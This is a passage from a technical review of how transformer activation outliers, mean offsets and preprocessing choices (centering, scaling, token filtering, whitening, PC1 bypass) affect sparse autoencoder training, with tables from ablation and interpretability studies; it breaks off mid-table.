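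In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) had already connected dead features to low rank in language models. They studied the outputs of attention blocks, which fill fewer directions than the residual stream. In an SAE with a million features on Llama-3.1-8B, they reduced the share of dead features from 87% to below 1% by initializing the features within the high-variance directions and using an optimizer that does not update inactive features. The same initialization did not work for Evo1, where it reduced the share of dead features only when it confined all features to one or two directions, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

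### Which models are affected

Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead features on the middle layers of all the language models they tried, but on many protein and vision models, most features stayed dead even with the best settings. In practice, mean offsets therefore cause dead features mainly in biological and vision models.

This contrast rests on narrow evidence from language models. The study included only GPT-2, Pythia and ModernBERT, none with much more than 400 million parameters. Some of their layers also started with many dead features, for example 33% in layer 11 of GPT-2 and 68% in layer 5 of ModernBERT, although centering left none dead.

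Other language models have larger offsets. Timkey and van Schijndel measured an average cosine of 0.981 in layer 11 of XLNet, which corresponds to a γ of about 7. At that value, the formula predicts that 28% of features start out dead by ReLU. Measuring γ takes one pass over a batch of activations, so researchers can check a new model before training an SAE on it.

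## Normalizing activations before training a sparse autoencoder

Centering removes a mean offset but leaves the variance of every direction unchanged, so a high-variance dimension or a massive activation can still dominate an SAE's training loss. Most SAE developers therefore also rescale the activations or leave out some tokens. These methods differ in which errors the loss weights most and in whether a researcher can convert the SAE's output back into activations the language model can use.

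### Five options

In the table, x is an activation vector, μ is the mean, σᵢ is the standard deviation of coordinate i, and λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component vᵢ. The third column assumes that training computes the squared error on the transformed activations.

| Option | SAE input | What the loss counts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale factor | x/s | Same as before | Multiply by s |
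| Per-token norm | (x − μ)/‖x − μ‖ | Error relative to each token's length | Store one length per token |
| Dropping tokens | x, for the tokens kept | Errors on the remaining tokens only | Not possible for dropped tokens |
| Per-coordinate scaling | (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ | Error relative to each coordinate's variance | Multiply by σᵢ, add μᵢ |
| PCA whitening | vᵢᵀ(x − μ)/√λᵢ | Error relative to each component's variance | Multiply by √λᵢ, rotate back, add μ |

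Layer normalization subtracts the mean of each token's coordinates and then scales the result, so undoing it requires storing the mean and the scale factor for each token.

A single scale factor s divides every variance by s², which cancels in PC1's share:

w₁ = (λ₁/s²) / Σ(λᵢ/s²) = λ₁ / Σλᵢ.

FVU doesn't change either, because s² divides both the error and the total variance. Delisle and Tan's crosscoder results are consistent with this. When they gave each of the two sets of activations its own scale factor, only 2 to 3% of the top 50 features were shared between seeds, no better than with one common factor.

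The other options reduce dominance, but not for every form of outlier. Suppose hidden states have 767 ordinary coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, plus one outlier coordinate. In the first case, the outlier has a standard deviation of 100 across all tokens. In the second, it takes the value 2,500 on one token in 128 and behaves like an ordinary coordinate on the rest. The table gives the outlier's share of the total variance.

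| Option | High-variance dimension | Massive activation |
|---|---|---|
| None, or one scale factor | 93% | 98% |
| Per-token norm | 72% | 3% |
| Dropping tokens of extreme length | 93% | 0.1% |
| Per-coordinate scaling or whitening | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Per-token scaling handles the massive activation by making the few very long tokens as short as the others. It helps much less with the high-variance dimension, which makes up most of the length of most tokens. It also shrinks the ordinary coordinates of the tokens with the spike to about 1/2,500, so those coordinates contribute almost nothing to the loss.

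*ScopeSAE* (2026) gets the same weighting without rescaling the input. It trains one SAE on hidden states from several layers and divides each token's squared error by the squared length of its hidden state. However, the encoder still receives long vectors, which can matter when tokens compete for features. Naihin and Stambler note that in a BatchTopK SAE, a longer hidden state raises all of a token's feature pre-activations, so the token gets more of the batch's active features regardless of its content. They argue that this length is irrelevant to the model, whose blocks normalize the hidden state before processing it. When they made the influence of length learnable, training never returned it to that of the ordinary dot product.

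### What released dictionaries do

Anthropic multiplies all activations by one scale factor. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, scaled the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet so that their average squared length equaled the number of coordinates, d. The April 2024 training notes by Conerly and colleagues, which they cite for the details, instead set the average length to √d, as does the January 2025 version of the recipe. The two rules agree only if all activation vectors have the same length. If one token in 128 has an activation vector 100 times as long as the others, the rule based on squared length makes the ordinary vectors about one fifth as long as the other rule does.

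This scaling is meant to give a sparsity penalty the same effect in models of different sizes, but a dominant outlier prevents this. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 holds 99.89% of the variance, so scaling the centered activations to an average squared length of 1 leaves the part outside PC1 with an average squared length of only about 0.001. Relative to that part, a penalty on the number of active features is about 890 times as strong as in a model without outliers. An L1 penalty is about 30 times as strong, because it shrinks along with the activations. TopK SAEs avoid this problem because they have no sparsity penalty.

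Google DeepMind trained the SAEs for its Gemma models on activations scaled by a single factor so that their average squared length was 1 (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024, *Gemma Scope*). Without this scaling, settings tuned on one layer would not transfer to another, because raw lengths can differ by orders of magnitude between layers. The team excluded start-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens from both training and evaluation. After training, they built the factor into the SAEs' parameters so that the SAEs accept raw activations. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) kept this method for Gemma 3, with a separate factor for each layer in SAEs that span several layers.

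For OpenAI's GPT-2 sparse autoencoders, Gao and colleagues normalize each token's activation separately. They subtract the mean of its coordinates and scale the result to length 1, both before encoding and before computing the error. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen team, 2026) covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. It filters out activations with extremely large norms to stabilize training but does not state the cutoff. These outliers were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token.

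Delisle and Tan measured how well these dictionaries reconstruct activations outside PC1. The last column gives the median ratio of content FVU to total FVU, which is close to 1 when total FVU is a good estimate of content FVU.

| Dictionaries | Preprocessing | Content FVU ÷ total FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope (Llama-3.1-8B) | Start, end and padding tokens left out | 1.02 |
| OpenAI (GPT-2) | Layer normalization of each token | 1.03 |
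| Gemma Scope (Gemma 2) | One factor; start, end and padding tokens left out | 1.05 |
| Gemma Scope 2 (Gemma-3-1B) | One factor; start, end and padding tokens left out | 2.1 |
| Qwen-Scope (Qwen3-8B), all tokens | Extreme norms left out of training | 98.8 |
| Qwen-Scope (Qwen3-8B), filtered tokens | Extreme norms left out of training and evaluation | about 1.03 |

The two Gemma suites use nearly the same preprocessing but have different ratios, so a good ratio depends on the model as well as the method. If the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, a ratio of 2.1 for Gemma-3-1B without the special tokens means that PC1 still holds about 52% of the variance. That variance must come from ordinary tokens, and a single scale factor cannot reduce it. Gemma Scope's median ratio is low, but the ratio varies somewhat between layers. In layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B it is 1.56, which implies a PC1 share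 of about 36%.

The GPT-2 result depends on the scale on which the error is measured. For the same dictionary, the ratio was 1.03 on normalized activations and 10.9 after Delisle and Tan converted back to the original scale, which gives tokens with very large activation norms their full weight again. An SAE with a low FVU on normalized activations therefore may not have a low FVU on the activations the model uses.

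The length of the evaluation texts also affects the ratio of content FVU to total FVU. For a released Pythia-160M dictionary, the ratio was 8.1 with 128-token inputs and 1.5 with 2,049-token inputs. Total FVU rose from 2.4% to 11.9% over that range, while content FVU fell from 19.4% to 17.8%. Total FVU would therefore make the dictionary seem about five times worse on long inputs, even though it reconstructs the content slightly better there.

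### Leaving tokens out

The ratio of 98.8 for Qwen-Scope comes from evaluating SAEs on tokens that their training excluded. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. In layers 7 and 18 of Qwen3-8B, all three removed the same 0.8% of activations. In layer 7, removing them reduced PC1's share from 99.7% to 2.9% and, for the SAE with 50 active features, reduced content FVU from 17,843% to 24.7%. An FVU above 100% is worse than predicting the mean, so this SAE's output is useless on the excluded tokens.

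Total FVU can hide such a failure. The equivalent SAE in layer 18 had a total FVU of 22.5% on all tokens and 32.9% on the filtered ones, so it appeared to do better with the excluded tokens included. But its content FVU was much worse on all tokens (2,077%) than on the filtered ones (33.7%).

The cutoff matters more in late layers. At layer 30, a cutoff of 20 times the median removed nothing and left PC1 with 75% of the variance, while a cutoff of 5 times the median reduced PC1's share to 8%. *Qwen-Scope* does not state its cutoff, so its late-layer dictionaries are harder to evaluate than its early ones.

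A cutoff for excluding outlier activations is safer if it is based on the median rather than the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues, analyzing attention outputs, excluded activations with norms more than five standard deviations from the mean. This works if outliers are as rare as they report, but outliers also inflate the standard deviation. If a share p of tokens has one very large norm and the rest are near zero, the large norm lies √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean. Once p exceeds 1/26, or about 4%, the cutoff no longer excludes these tokens, however large their norm. The median changes little until outliers make up nearly half the tokens.

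Dropping the first position is simpler but less dependable. It cut PC1's share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, but only from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B. In Llama-3.1-8B it works only if the text begins with the start-of-text token. Without that token, dropping the first position cut PC1's share only from 98% to 91%.

In Gemma-2-2B, leaving out position zero lowered the share only from 77% to 67%, while leaving out special tokens lowered it to 15%. With longer inputs, leaving out position zero had no effect, probably because padding at the front of the input had moved the start-of-text token to a later position. Choosing which tokens to leave out by identity or norm avoids this mistake.

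Delisle and Tan measured how filtering affects training by training SAEs with and without activations whose centered norm exceeded ten times the median. The table gives content FVU, where "ordinary" tokens are those below the cutoff.

| Model | Standard, all tokens | Filtered, all tokens | Standard, ordinary | Filtered, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.7% | 7,687% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.1% | 185% | 22.9% | 22.8% |
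| Gemma-2-2B | 19.8% | 2,427% | 19.8% | 19.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.3% | 25,329% | 27.8% | 34.3% |

Filtering improved reconstruction of ordinary tokens by less than 2% in three models and made it 23% worse in Qwen. Replacing every hidden state with the filtered SAE's reconstruction also badly damaged predictions. GPT-2's loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 with the standard SAE. Researchers can avoid this damage by keeping the original activations at the excluded tokens, but then the SAE doesn't explain those tokens.

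Filtering may have worked poorly in Qwen because the activations were centered before the tokens were filtered. As suggested for Qwen's dead features, tokens with very large activation norms may have pulled the training mean far from the activations of all other tokens. If the filtered SAE still received activations centered on that mean, filtering removed those tokens but kept the offset they had caused. This would not explain why filtering did worse than no filtering, but it is a reason to recompute the mean after removing tokens.

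Another option is to keep the unusual tokens but train a separate SAE on them. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* does this for DINOv2 and scales each group of tokens by its own factor, so that every group has an average squared length of 1. But the groups then don't share a dictionary, so the study has to compare their features indirectly, for example by the images that activate them most.

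### Whitening in sparse autoencoder training

Saraswatula and Klindt tested whitening on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They trained ReLU and TopK SAEs with about 16,000 or 66,000 features. The ReLU SAEs used three L1 penalty strengths, and the TopK SAEs used 80 or 160 active features. They report 40 configurations, each trained with and without whitening, but the settings they list give only 20, so 40 is probably the total number of SAEs.

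The evaluation used SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. Sparse probing used only the best feature. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether deleting a few features can stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender when predicting profession. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether deleting the features for one class reduces accuracy only for that class. The cross-entropy score measures how well the model still predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions.

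| Test | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Cross-entropy score | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |

Whitening improved sparse probing by about 7% in both ReLU and TopK SAEs and lowered explained variance by about 5%. It also improved SCR and TPP in ReLU SAEs, but the changes in TopK SAEs were not statistically significant. The 372% increase in TPP started from almost zero, and the whitened ReLU SAEs still scored below the unwhitened TopK SAEs on both SCR and TPP.

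These results do not show what happens when the loss gives every direction equal weight, because Saraswatula and Klindt undo the whitening before they compute the reconstruction loss. Let eᵢ be the error along component i, in the original units. The two possible losses are

- on the whitened activations, Σ eᵢ²/λᵢ;
- after undoing the whitening, Σ eᵢ².

The second is the ordinary squared error. If PC1 holds 97% of the variance, a 1% error in reconstructing it adds as much to the loss as it would without whitening. Training therefore favors using features to reconstruct PC1 just as strongly.

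Whitening can still change the result in other ways. It evens out the encoder's inputs, which makes training easier. In a ReLU SAE, the L1 penalty applies to feature activations in the whitened space, so whitening lowers the penalty for representing large components and raises it for small ones. In a TopK SAE whose feature directions have length 1, the k active features are those with the largest contributions in the whitened space. The change in the L1 penalty might explain why only ReLU SAEs improved on SCR and TPP, although the study did not test this.

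Saraswatula and Klindt suggest that variance explained fell because whitening gives equal importance to all directions, including noisy ones. The first loss would naturally produce this drop. The drop does not follow directly from the second loss, which still gives noisy, low-variance directions little weight, but whitening could cause it indirectly by changing which features are active.

The theoretical argument for whitening comes from a simulation with only two dimensions, where the sparsest solutions matched the true features better after whitening. The paper presents this as intuition and says the behavior of real activations needs more study.

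The SAEs also explained only 77 to 84% of the variance. If PC1 had been as dominant as in Delisle and Tan's data for the same two models, an SAE that reconstructed PC1 well would have explained more than 90%. The activations in this study probably had weaker outliers, so its results are better evidence about whitening in general than about whitening as a correction for outliers.

### Whitening, layer normalization and PC1 bypass compared

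Delisle and Tan compared several kinds of preprocessing on the same data, including PC1 bypass, which carries PC1 around the SAE. The bypassed SAEs had 63 active features plus the PC1 value, and the others had 64. The table gives content FVU on all tokens, computed after undoing the preprocessing.

| Model | Standard | Layer normalization | Whitening | PC1 bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.7% | 13.8% | 13.4% | 13.4% |
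| Pythia-1.4B | 22.1% | 22.2% | 21.8% | 21.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 20.0% | 19.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.3% | 47.4% | 19.6% | 20.2% |

In Qwen, whitening lowered content error by 39.4% and bypass lowered it by 37.6%. Total error rose to 2.4 times the standard value with whitening but fell with bypass. When FVU is split into PC1 and content, about three quarters of the whitened SAE's total error lies along PC1. That error is large only because PC1 has so much variance, and the SAE still reconstructed more than 99.9% of that variance. The extra error did not harm predictions, as the model's loss was 2.465 with both corrections and 2.505 with the standard SAE.

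The two corrections perform similarly in Qwen because they are nearly the same operation there. To avoid magnifying tiny variances, Delisle and Tan divided each component by √(λᵢ + ε) instead of √λᵢ, with ε set to 0.0001 times the variance of PC1. In Qwen, the variances of the other 3,583 components add up to only about 12ε, so at most a dozen of them can exceed ε. The transform divides each of the rest by a number between √ε and 1.41√ε. It therefore shrinks PC1 drastically and leaves the relative sizes of most other components almost unchanged.

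This comparison is therefore good evidence for reducing PC1 but weak evidence for equalizing all directions. Content error rose slightly in Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 is least dominant and the transform came closest to full whitening. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, whitening reduced content error by less than 2%, and the model's loss was slightly higher than with the standard SAE.

Layer normalization did not help much in any model and made content error 47% worse in Qwen. One likely reason is that a small relative error on a very long token becomes a large absolute error when a researcher restores the token's length. If a token has length 5,000 and the SAE's error is 1%, the restored error is 50, which could exceed the whole content of an ordinary token. Scaling each token to length 1 without subtracting the average of its coordinates gave almost the same results in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, the two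 models with figures for both versions. Combining layer normalization with bypass was worse than bypass alone in both models.

### Matching the method to the outlier

Centering is enough to correct a mean offset, and rescaling cannot replace it. Dividing all activations by a single constant changes the mean and the standard deviations by the same factor, so γ, the ratio that predicts how many features start out dead, stays the same. Scaling each token's activation vector separately without centering also fails, because it changes the vectors' lengths but not the direction they share.

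For massive activations, the best method depends on whether the SAE must cover the affected tokens. If a study concerns only ordinary text, excluding tokens whose norm exceeds a cutoff set relative to the median almost completely removes the dominance of massive activations. The researcher should then recompute the center and report the cutoff, so that others can evaluate the SAE on the same tokens. If the SAE must reconstruct every token, PC1 bypass is a better choice than per-token scaling. Scaling did no better than PC1 bypass in any of Delisle and Tan's four models, and did far worse in Qwen.

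Dropping tokens or rescaling each one does not remove a high-variance dimension, because the dimension is large on most tokens. Scaling each coordinate separately should work if the variance lies along single coordinates, although Delisle and Tan did not include this method in their comparison. If the dominant directions are not aligned with single coordinates, as in Evo1, a researcher needs to whiten the activations or bypass the leading components. Whitening stops the dominant direction from controlling the training only if the loss also uses the whitened activations.

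Comparing PC1's share of the variance before and after excluding the tokens with the largest activation norms helps distinguish massive activations from a dimension that varies widely across ordinary tokens. In layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, the share drops from 99.7% to 2.9%, which points to massive activations. If it had stayed high, a widely varying dimension would have been the more likely cause.

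## Whether the corrections throw away real information

All the corrections described so far remove outlier dimensions or give them less weight. Whether this discards anything real depends on whether the model uses those dimensions, whether they carry information about the input, and whether a given correction loses that information. A model can depend on a dimension that carries no information about the input. For example, if a coordinate equals 50 on every token, it cannot help tell tokens apart, so subtracting its mean before comparing them loses nothing. But removing the 50 from the running model could ruin its predictions, because training fitted the later weights to that value.

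### Removing outliers from a running model

The usual test of whether a model uses a coordinate is ablation, which means setting it to zero and measuring how the output changes. Timkey and van Schijndel ablated single coordinates in the last four layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, and computed the KL divergence between the original and ablated models' outputs, averaged over 10,000 predictions. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, ablating the rogue dimensions, the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity, barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's effect on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was milder in BERT. Rogue dimensions often had more effect on predictions than other coordinates, but much less than their share of the cosine would suggest.

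In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found that removing two or three coordinates could severely degrade a model's performance. They looked for coordinates whose LayerNorm scale and shift are both unusually large in many layers, and set those parameters to zero in every layer. The table shows each model's loss when filling in masked words, where lower is better.

| Model | Coordinates removed | Full model | Random coordinates removed | Outliers removed |
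|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) confirmed the effect in BERT over five fine-tuning runs. MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Removing the same two coordinates lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4%, while removing two random coordinates had no effect.

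### Why the ablations disagree

Much of the conflict comes from differences in which layers were tested. Kovaleva and colleagues also removed BERT's two outliers from only some of its 12 layers. Removing them from the first or last layer alone did little harm, and removing them from the last two layers raised the loss only from 2.30 to 2.67. The contrast is clearest in XLNet, where removing two coordinates from all layers raised the loss from 5.2 to 8.4, but Timkey and van Schijndel found that the model's dominant coordinate hardly matters in the last layer.

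A coordinate in an early layer feeds into every later attention and feed-forward block, while one in the last layer can affect only the logits. If a last-layer coordinate's output weights are nearly the same for every token in the vocabulary, it adds about the same amount to every logit, and the softmax cancels that shared amount.

The studies also chose coordinates differently. Timkey and van Schijndel ranked them by their contribution to cosine similarity. For XLNet, GPT-2 and two other models, Kovaleva and colleagues tried removing each coordinate and selected the ones whose removal did the most damage. Puccetti and colleagues counted a coordinate as an outlier only if removing it did at least five times as much harm as usual, so their results cannot show that large coordinates are important in general. This definition may also explain why they found no outliers in the speech model wav2vec2,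 where the keyword-spotting study found rogue dimensions.

Removing coordinates one at a time can also understate their joint effect. Kovaleva and colleagues tested a larger GPT-2 than Timkey and van Schijndel did. Removing one coordinate raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, while removing six together increased perplexity more than 300-fold.

Setting a coordinate to zero after a normalization doesn't change the other coordinates, but setting it to zero before the normalization rescales them all. In the logit lens example with one coordinate at 2,000, removing that coordinate before the normalization would make the others 31 times as large. A model could fail because of this rescaling even if the coordinate had no other role.

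Outliers in the last layer are not always harmless, either. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco and colleagues removed all the outlier dimensions from the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, then had the models predict the next token for 50,000 Wikipedia passages. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its absolute value was among the largest 1% of all activations in the layer on at least half of the inputs.

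| Model | Outliers removed | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |

Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In Gemma-9B and OPT-13B, the outliers' contributions to the logits of the tokens they favor add up to almost zero, which is consistent with the lack of damage from removing them. These two models resemble GPT-2 and XLNet in Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, but the other six do not. Researchers therefore need to test each model to learn whether it uses its last-layer outliers.

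### Why zero is a poor replacement value

Ablation can show that a model depends on a coordinate, but a model can depend on a coordinate that carries no information. A mean offset is the clearest example. In Pythia-12B, last-layer outliers give frequent tokens a constant boost of about 5 logits, which changes the odds between two tokens about 150-fold. Setting the outliers to zero removes this boost, but the other coordinates still lower the logits of words such as "the" to offset it.

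When Macocco and colleagues set every coordinate except the outliers to zero, accuracy was at most 7.4%. "The" and "a" together make up 7.5% of the correct answers, so the outliers alone provide little beyond a preference for common words.

Replacing a coordinate with its average value is a better test of whether it carries information, because this removes only the variation and keeps the constant part. Sun, Chen and colleagues compared this with zeroing for massive activations in LLaMA2. Setting the activations to zero destroyed the model's predictions, while fixing them at their averages made almost no difference. The model's predictions therefore depend on those activations being large, but depend little on their exact values.

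Removing outliers made all six affected models except Stable-12B predict a wider range of tokens and fewer frequent ones. Puccetti and colleagues found the opposite in BERT, which predicted frequent tokens more often without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the definition of an outlier may explain the difference. Another possible reason is that Puccetti and colleagues removed the outliers from every layer, and a model that can no longer process its input properly may default to common words.

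### Frequency, position and attention

Outlier dimensions carry some information about the input. Puccetti and colleagues found that the size of BERT's two outliers correlates with how often the current token appears in text like BERT's training data, much more strongly than the size of random coordinates does. For coordinate 381, the correlation was strongest in the middle layers, where removing that coordinate also did the most harm. For coordinate 308, it was strongest in the early layers, although removing that coordinate hurt word prediction most in the late layers.

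The outliers also help direct attention. In BERT, many attention heads concentrate on special tokens and punctuation. In the example that Puccetti and colleagues plotted, this pattern vanished when they removed the outliers. Across 1,500 text sequences, tokens with large outlier values tended to receive more attention from other tokens. This could explain why removing the outliers does so much damage even if those coordinates carry little information about a word's meaning.

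To test whether token frequency causes outliers, researchers trained three smaller BERT models on differently processed text. For one model, they often replaced common tokens with rare ones. That model scored 76.8% on MNLI, and removing either of its outliers lowered its score by at most 2.4 percentage points. The other two scored about 79%, and removing one coordinate lowered their scores by 13 and 32 points. The result supports a role for frequency, but the replacements also corrupted the text and weakened the model, which could have reduced its dependence on outliers for other reasons.

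Frequency and position are real properties of a token, so whether removing information about them is a loss depends on the research question. This information interferes with comparisons of word meanings, but researchers studying how models represent frequency need to keep the frequency information.

### One coordinate that predicts a label

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, tested whether a single outlier dimension can replace the whole hidden state. They fine-tuned eight models on five binary classification tasks. In each fine-tuned model, they took the coordinate with the highest variance and classified every input by whether that coordinate was above or below a threshold chosen on training data. The table gives the accuracy of the full model, then of the single coordinate. The task in SST-2 is to decide whether a film review is positive,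 and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Model | SST-2 | QNLI | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% → 91.7% | 87.8% → 85.9% | 81.9% → 79.7% |
| ALBERT | 91.9% → 84.3% | 91.3% → 88.2% | 85.4% → 80.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 94.5% → 92.2% | 91.4% → 91.4% | 84.7% → 75.0% |
| BERT | 91.9% → 77.6% | 90.1% → 69.7% | 83.6% → 69.4% |
| RoBERTa | 94.4% → 63.9% | 92.8% → 59.7% | 88.2% → 71.2% |

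A single coordinate nearly matches the full model's accuracy in GPT-2 but not in BERT or RoBERTa. On QNLI, though, BERT's coordinate with the fifth-highest variance scored less than 1% below the full model. The averages somewhat overstate how well a single coordinate does, because in some tasks one answer is correct more often than the others. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, always answering "yes" scores about 68%. GPT-2's single coordinate scored 74.1% and the full model 78.9%, so the coordinate kept only about half of the full model's improvement over always answering "yes".

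These results apply to fine-tuned models. A task with two answers needs only one number, and fine-tuning can store that number in a coordinate that previously held something else. Rudman and colleagues also found that coordinates with more variance predicted the label better, but the causation could run either way, since pushing two classes apart along a coordinate raises its variance. GPT-2's three largest outliers were the same before and after fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning stored the label in existing outliers.

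Deleting outlier dimensions before comparing a fine-tuned GPT-2 with the original may remove the main effect of the fine-tuning.

### Meaningful directions among the largest components

An outlier direction may also contain information that a language model uses without fine-tuning. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun and colleagues studied SAE features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, which many researchers had suspected were training artifacts. They took the activations in the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, removed the directions these features span, and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had far fewer frequently firing features. Removing the directions of an equal number of rarely firing features did not have this effect, so the frequent features reflect something in the model's activations.

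Some of these features track a token's distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others regulate the model's confidence through the final normalization, as entropy neurons do. A third group seems to follow the current topic. In one text, a pair of features in layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference.

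Sun and colleagues tested such pairs by steering the model toward one feature and asking an AI judge which of the two features the generated text matched. The judge found the casino pair's results unclear in 4% of cases when the comparison examples came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts. This suggests that the directions represent whatever idea is active in a given text, although Sun and colleagues do not consider it proof. Not all frequently firing features are outliers, and only one group of them lies almost entirely within the leading principal components. The study is therefore better evidence against dismissing widely active directions than about what PC1 contains.

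In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B alongside a small linear pathway, which could reconstruct up to 24 directions with no limit on how often they were active. The pathway captured the top principal components and the outlier dimensions. The SAEs then needed up to 84% fewer frequently firing features and did better on sparse probing.

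Removing the component the pathway had learned multiplied the model's loss by 7.5 and lowered the accuracy of classifying exam questions by topic from 98.7% to chance. Removing 2,048 topic-related SAE features barely changed that accuracy.

The topic result is a reason for caution about all-but-the-top, because Mu and Viswanath's rule of thumb would remove 23 components for Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 coordinates. That is almost as many as Deng and colleagues removed. However, a classifier trained before the removal could fail afterward even if other directions also represent the topic, so only a classifier retrained on what remains can show that the information is gone. After removing two leading components in Qwen3-8B, Holmström and colleagues found that classifiers could still identify a sentence's language.

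The rise in loss is harder to interpret. Removing the top 24 principal components, which are almost the same directions, multiplied the loss by only 2.8. If the model's normal loss is about 2.5, multiplying it by 7.5 gives almost 19, whereas giving every token the same probability would produce a loss of only 12.5. The damaged model must therefore make confident wrong predictions, which missing information alone would not cause. One possible reason is that Deng and colleagues subtracted a learned reconstruction, which may not exactly match the hidden state along those directions and could move it outside the range the later layers were trained on.

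### Which corrections delete information

Some corrections only shift, stretch or rotate the space, so a researcher who keeps the statistics can recover the original vectors exactly, while others permanently delete information.

| Correction | Reversible? | What is needed to undo it, or what is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction | Yes | The mean |
| Standardization | Yes, if every coordinate varies | Means and standard deviations |
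| Whitening, all components kept | Yes, if every component varies | The mean and the whitening matrix |
| Scaling each token to length 1 | Only with extra data | Each token's original length |
| Ranking | No | The sizes of the values |
| Clipping | No | How far values exceed the threshold |
| Deleting coordinates | No | All variation in those coordinates |
| All-but-the-top | No | Positions along the removed components |
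| Whitening, some components dropped | No | Positions along the dropped components |
| Leaving out tokens | No | Everything about those tokens |

PC1 bypass also avoids a loss, because Delisle and Tan add the removed part back after the SAE. Even an irreversible correction may do little harm if the remaining coordinates contain the same information. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed BERT's two outliers before fine-tuning instead of after it, scores on nine tests fell by only 0.7 to 2.9 points, so the model could learn the tasks without them. But this is weak evidence that the outliers were redundant, because even a BERT with random starting weights can learn these tasks fairly well.

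### A coordinate that standardization mutes

A reversible correction can still hide information from tools that sum over coordinates. Suppose a coordinate is 1,000 on 1% of tokens and follows a standard normal distribution on the rest. Its mean is 10, and its variance is

0.99 × (1 + 10²) + 0.01 × 990² ≈ 9,901,

so its standard deviation is 99.5. After standardization, the spikes are at 9.95. The ordinary tokens are centered on −0.10, with a standard deviation of only 0.01.

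After standardization, an ordinary coordinate adds 2 to the average squared distance between two tokens, while the coordinate with the spike adds only 0.0002 when neither token has the spike. That coordinate now does little more than mark which tokens have the spike, and any other information in it has almost no effect on cosine similarity or distance. A linear probe could recover that information only with a very large weight, which a ridge penalty would shrink to almost nothing.

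The problem comes from using one standard deviation for two very different groups of tokens. For a spike of size M on a share p of tokens, the standard deviation is about M√(p(1 − p)). With a spike of 2,500 on one token in 128, dividing by the standard deviation would shrink the coordinate's ordinary variation about 220-fold.

Clipping the coordinate at 5 before computing its statistics would reduce the standard deviation to about 1.1 and preserve nearly all the ordinary variation. It would also make all spikes equal, so a difference between 1,000 and 1,200 would disappear. Clipping is worth that loss if the exact size of a spike matters little to the model, as in LLaMA2.

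Suppressing one coordinate out of thousands rarely changes an overall similarity score much. It matters more when a study is about that coordinate or when fine-tuning has stored a label in it.

### How whitening amplifies noise

Whitening can have the opposite problem, because it can enlarge directions that contain nothing useful. Suppose sentence embeddings have 768 principal components. Fifty of them represent meaning, with a variance of 100 each, and all 768 components also have random noise with a variance of 1. The table compares a pair of sentences that have the same meaning but different noise to pairs of unrelated sentences, whose average cosine is zero.

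| Version | Cosine for the same meaning | Standard deviation for unrelated pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.87 | 0.12 | 7.0 |
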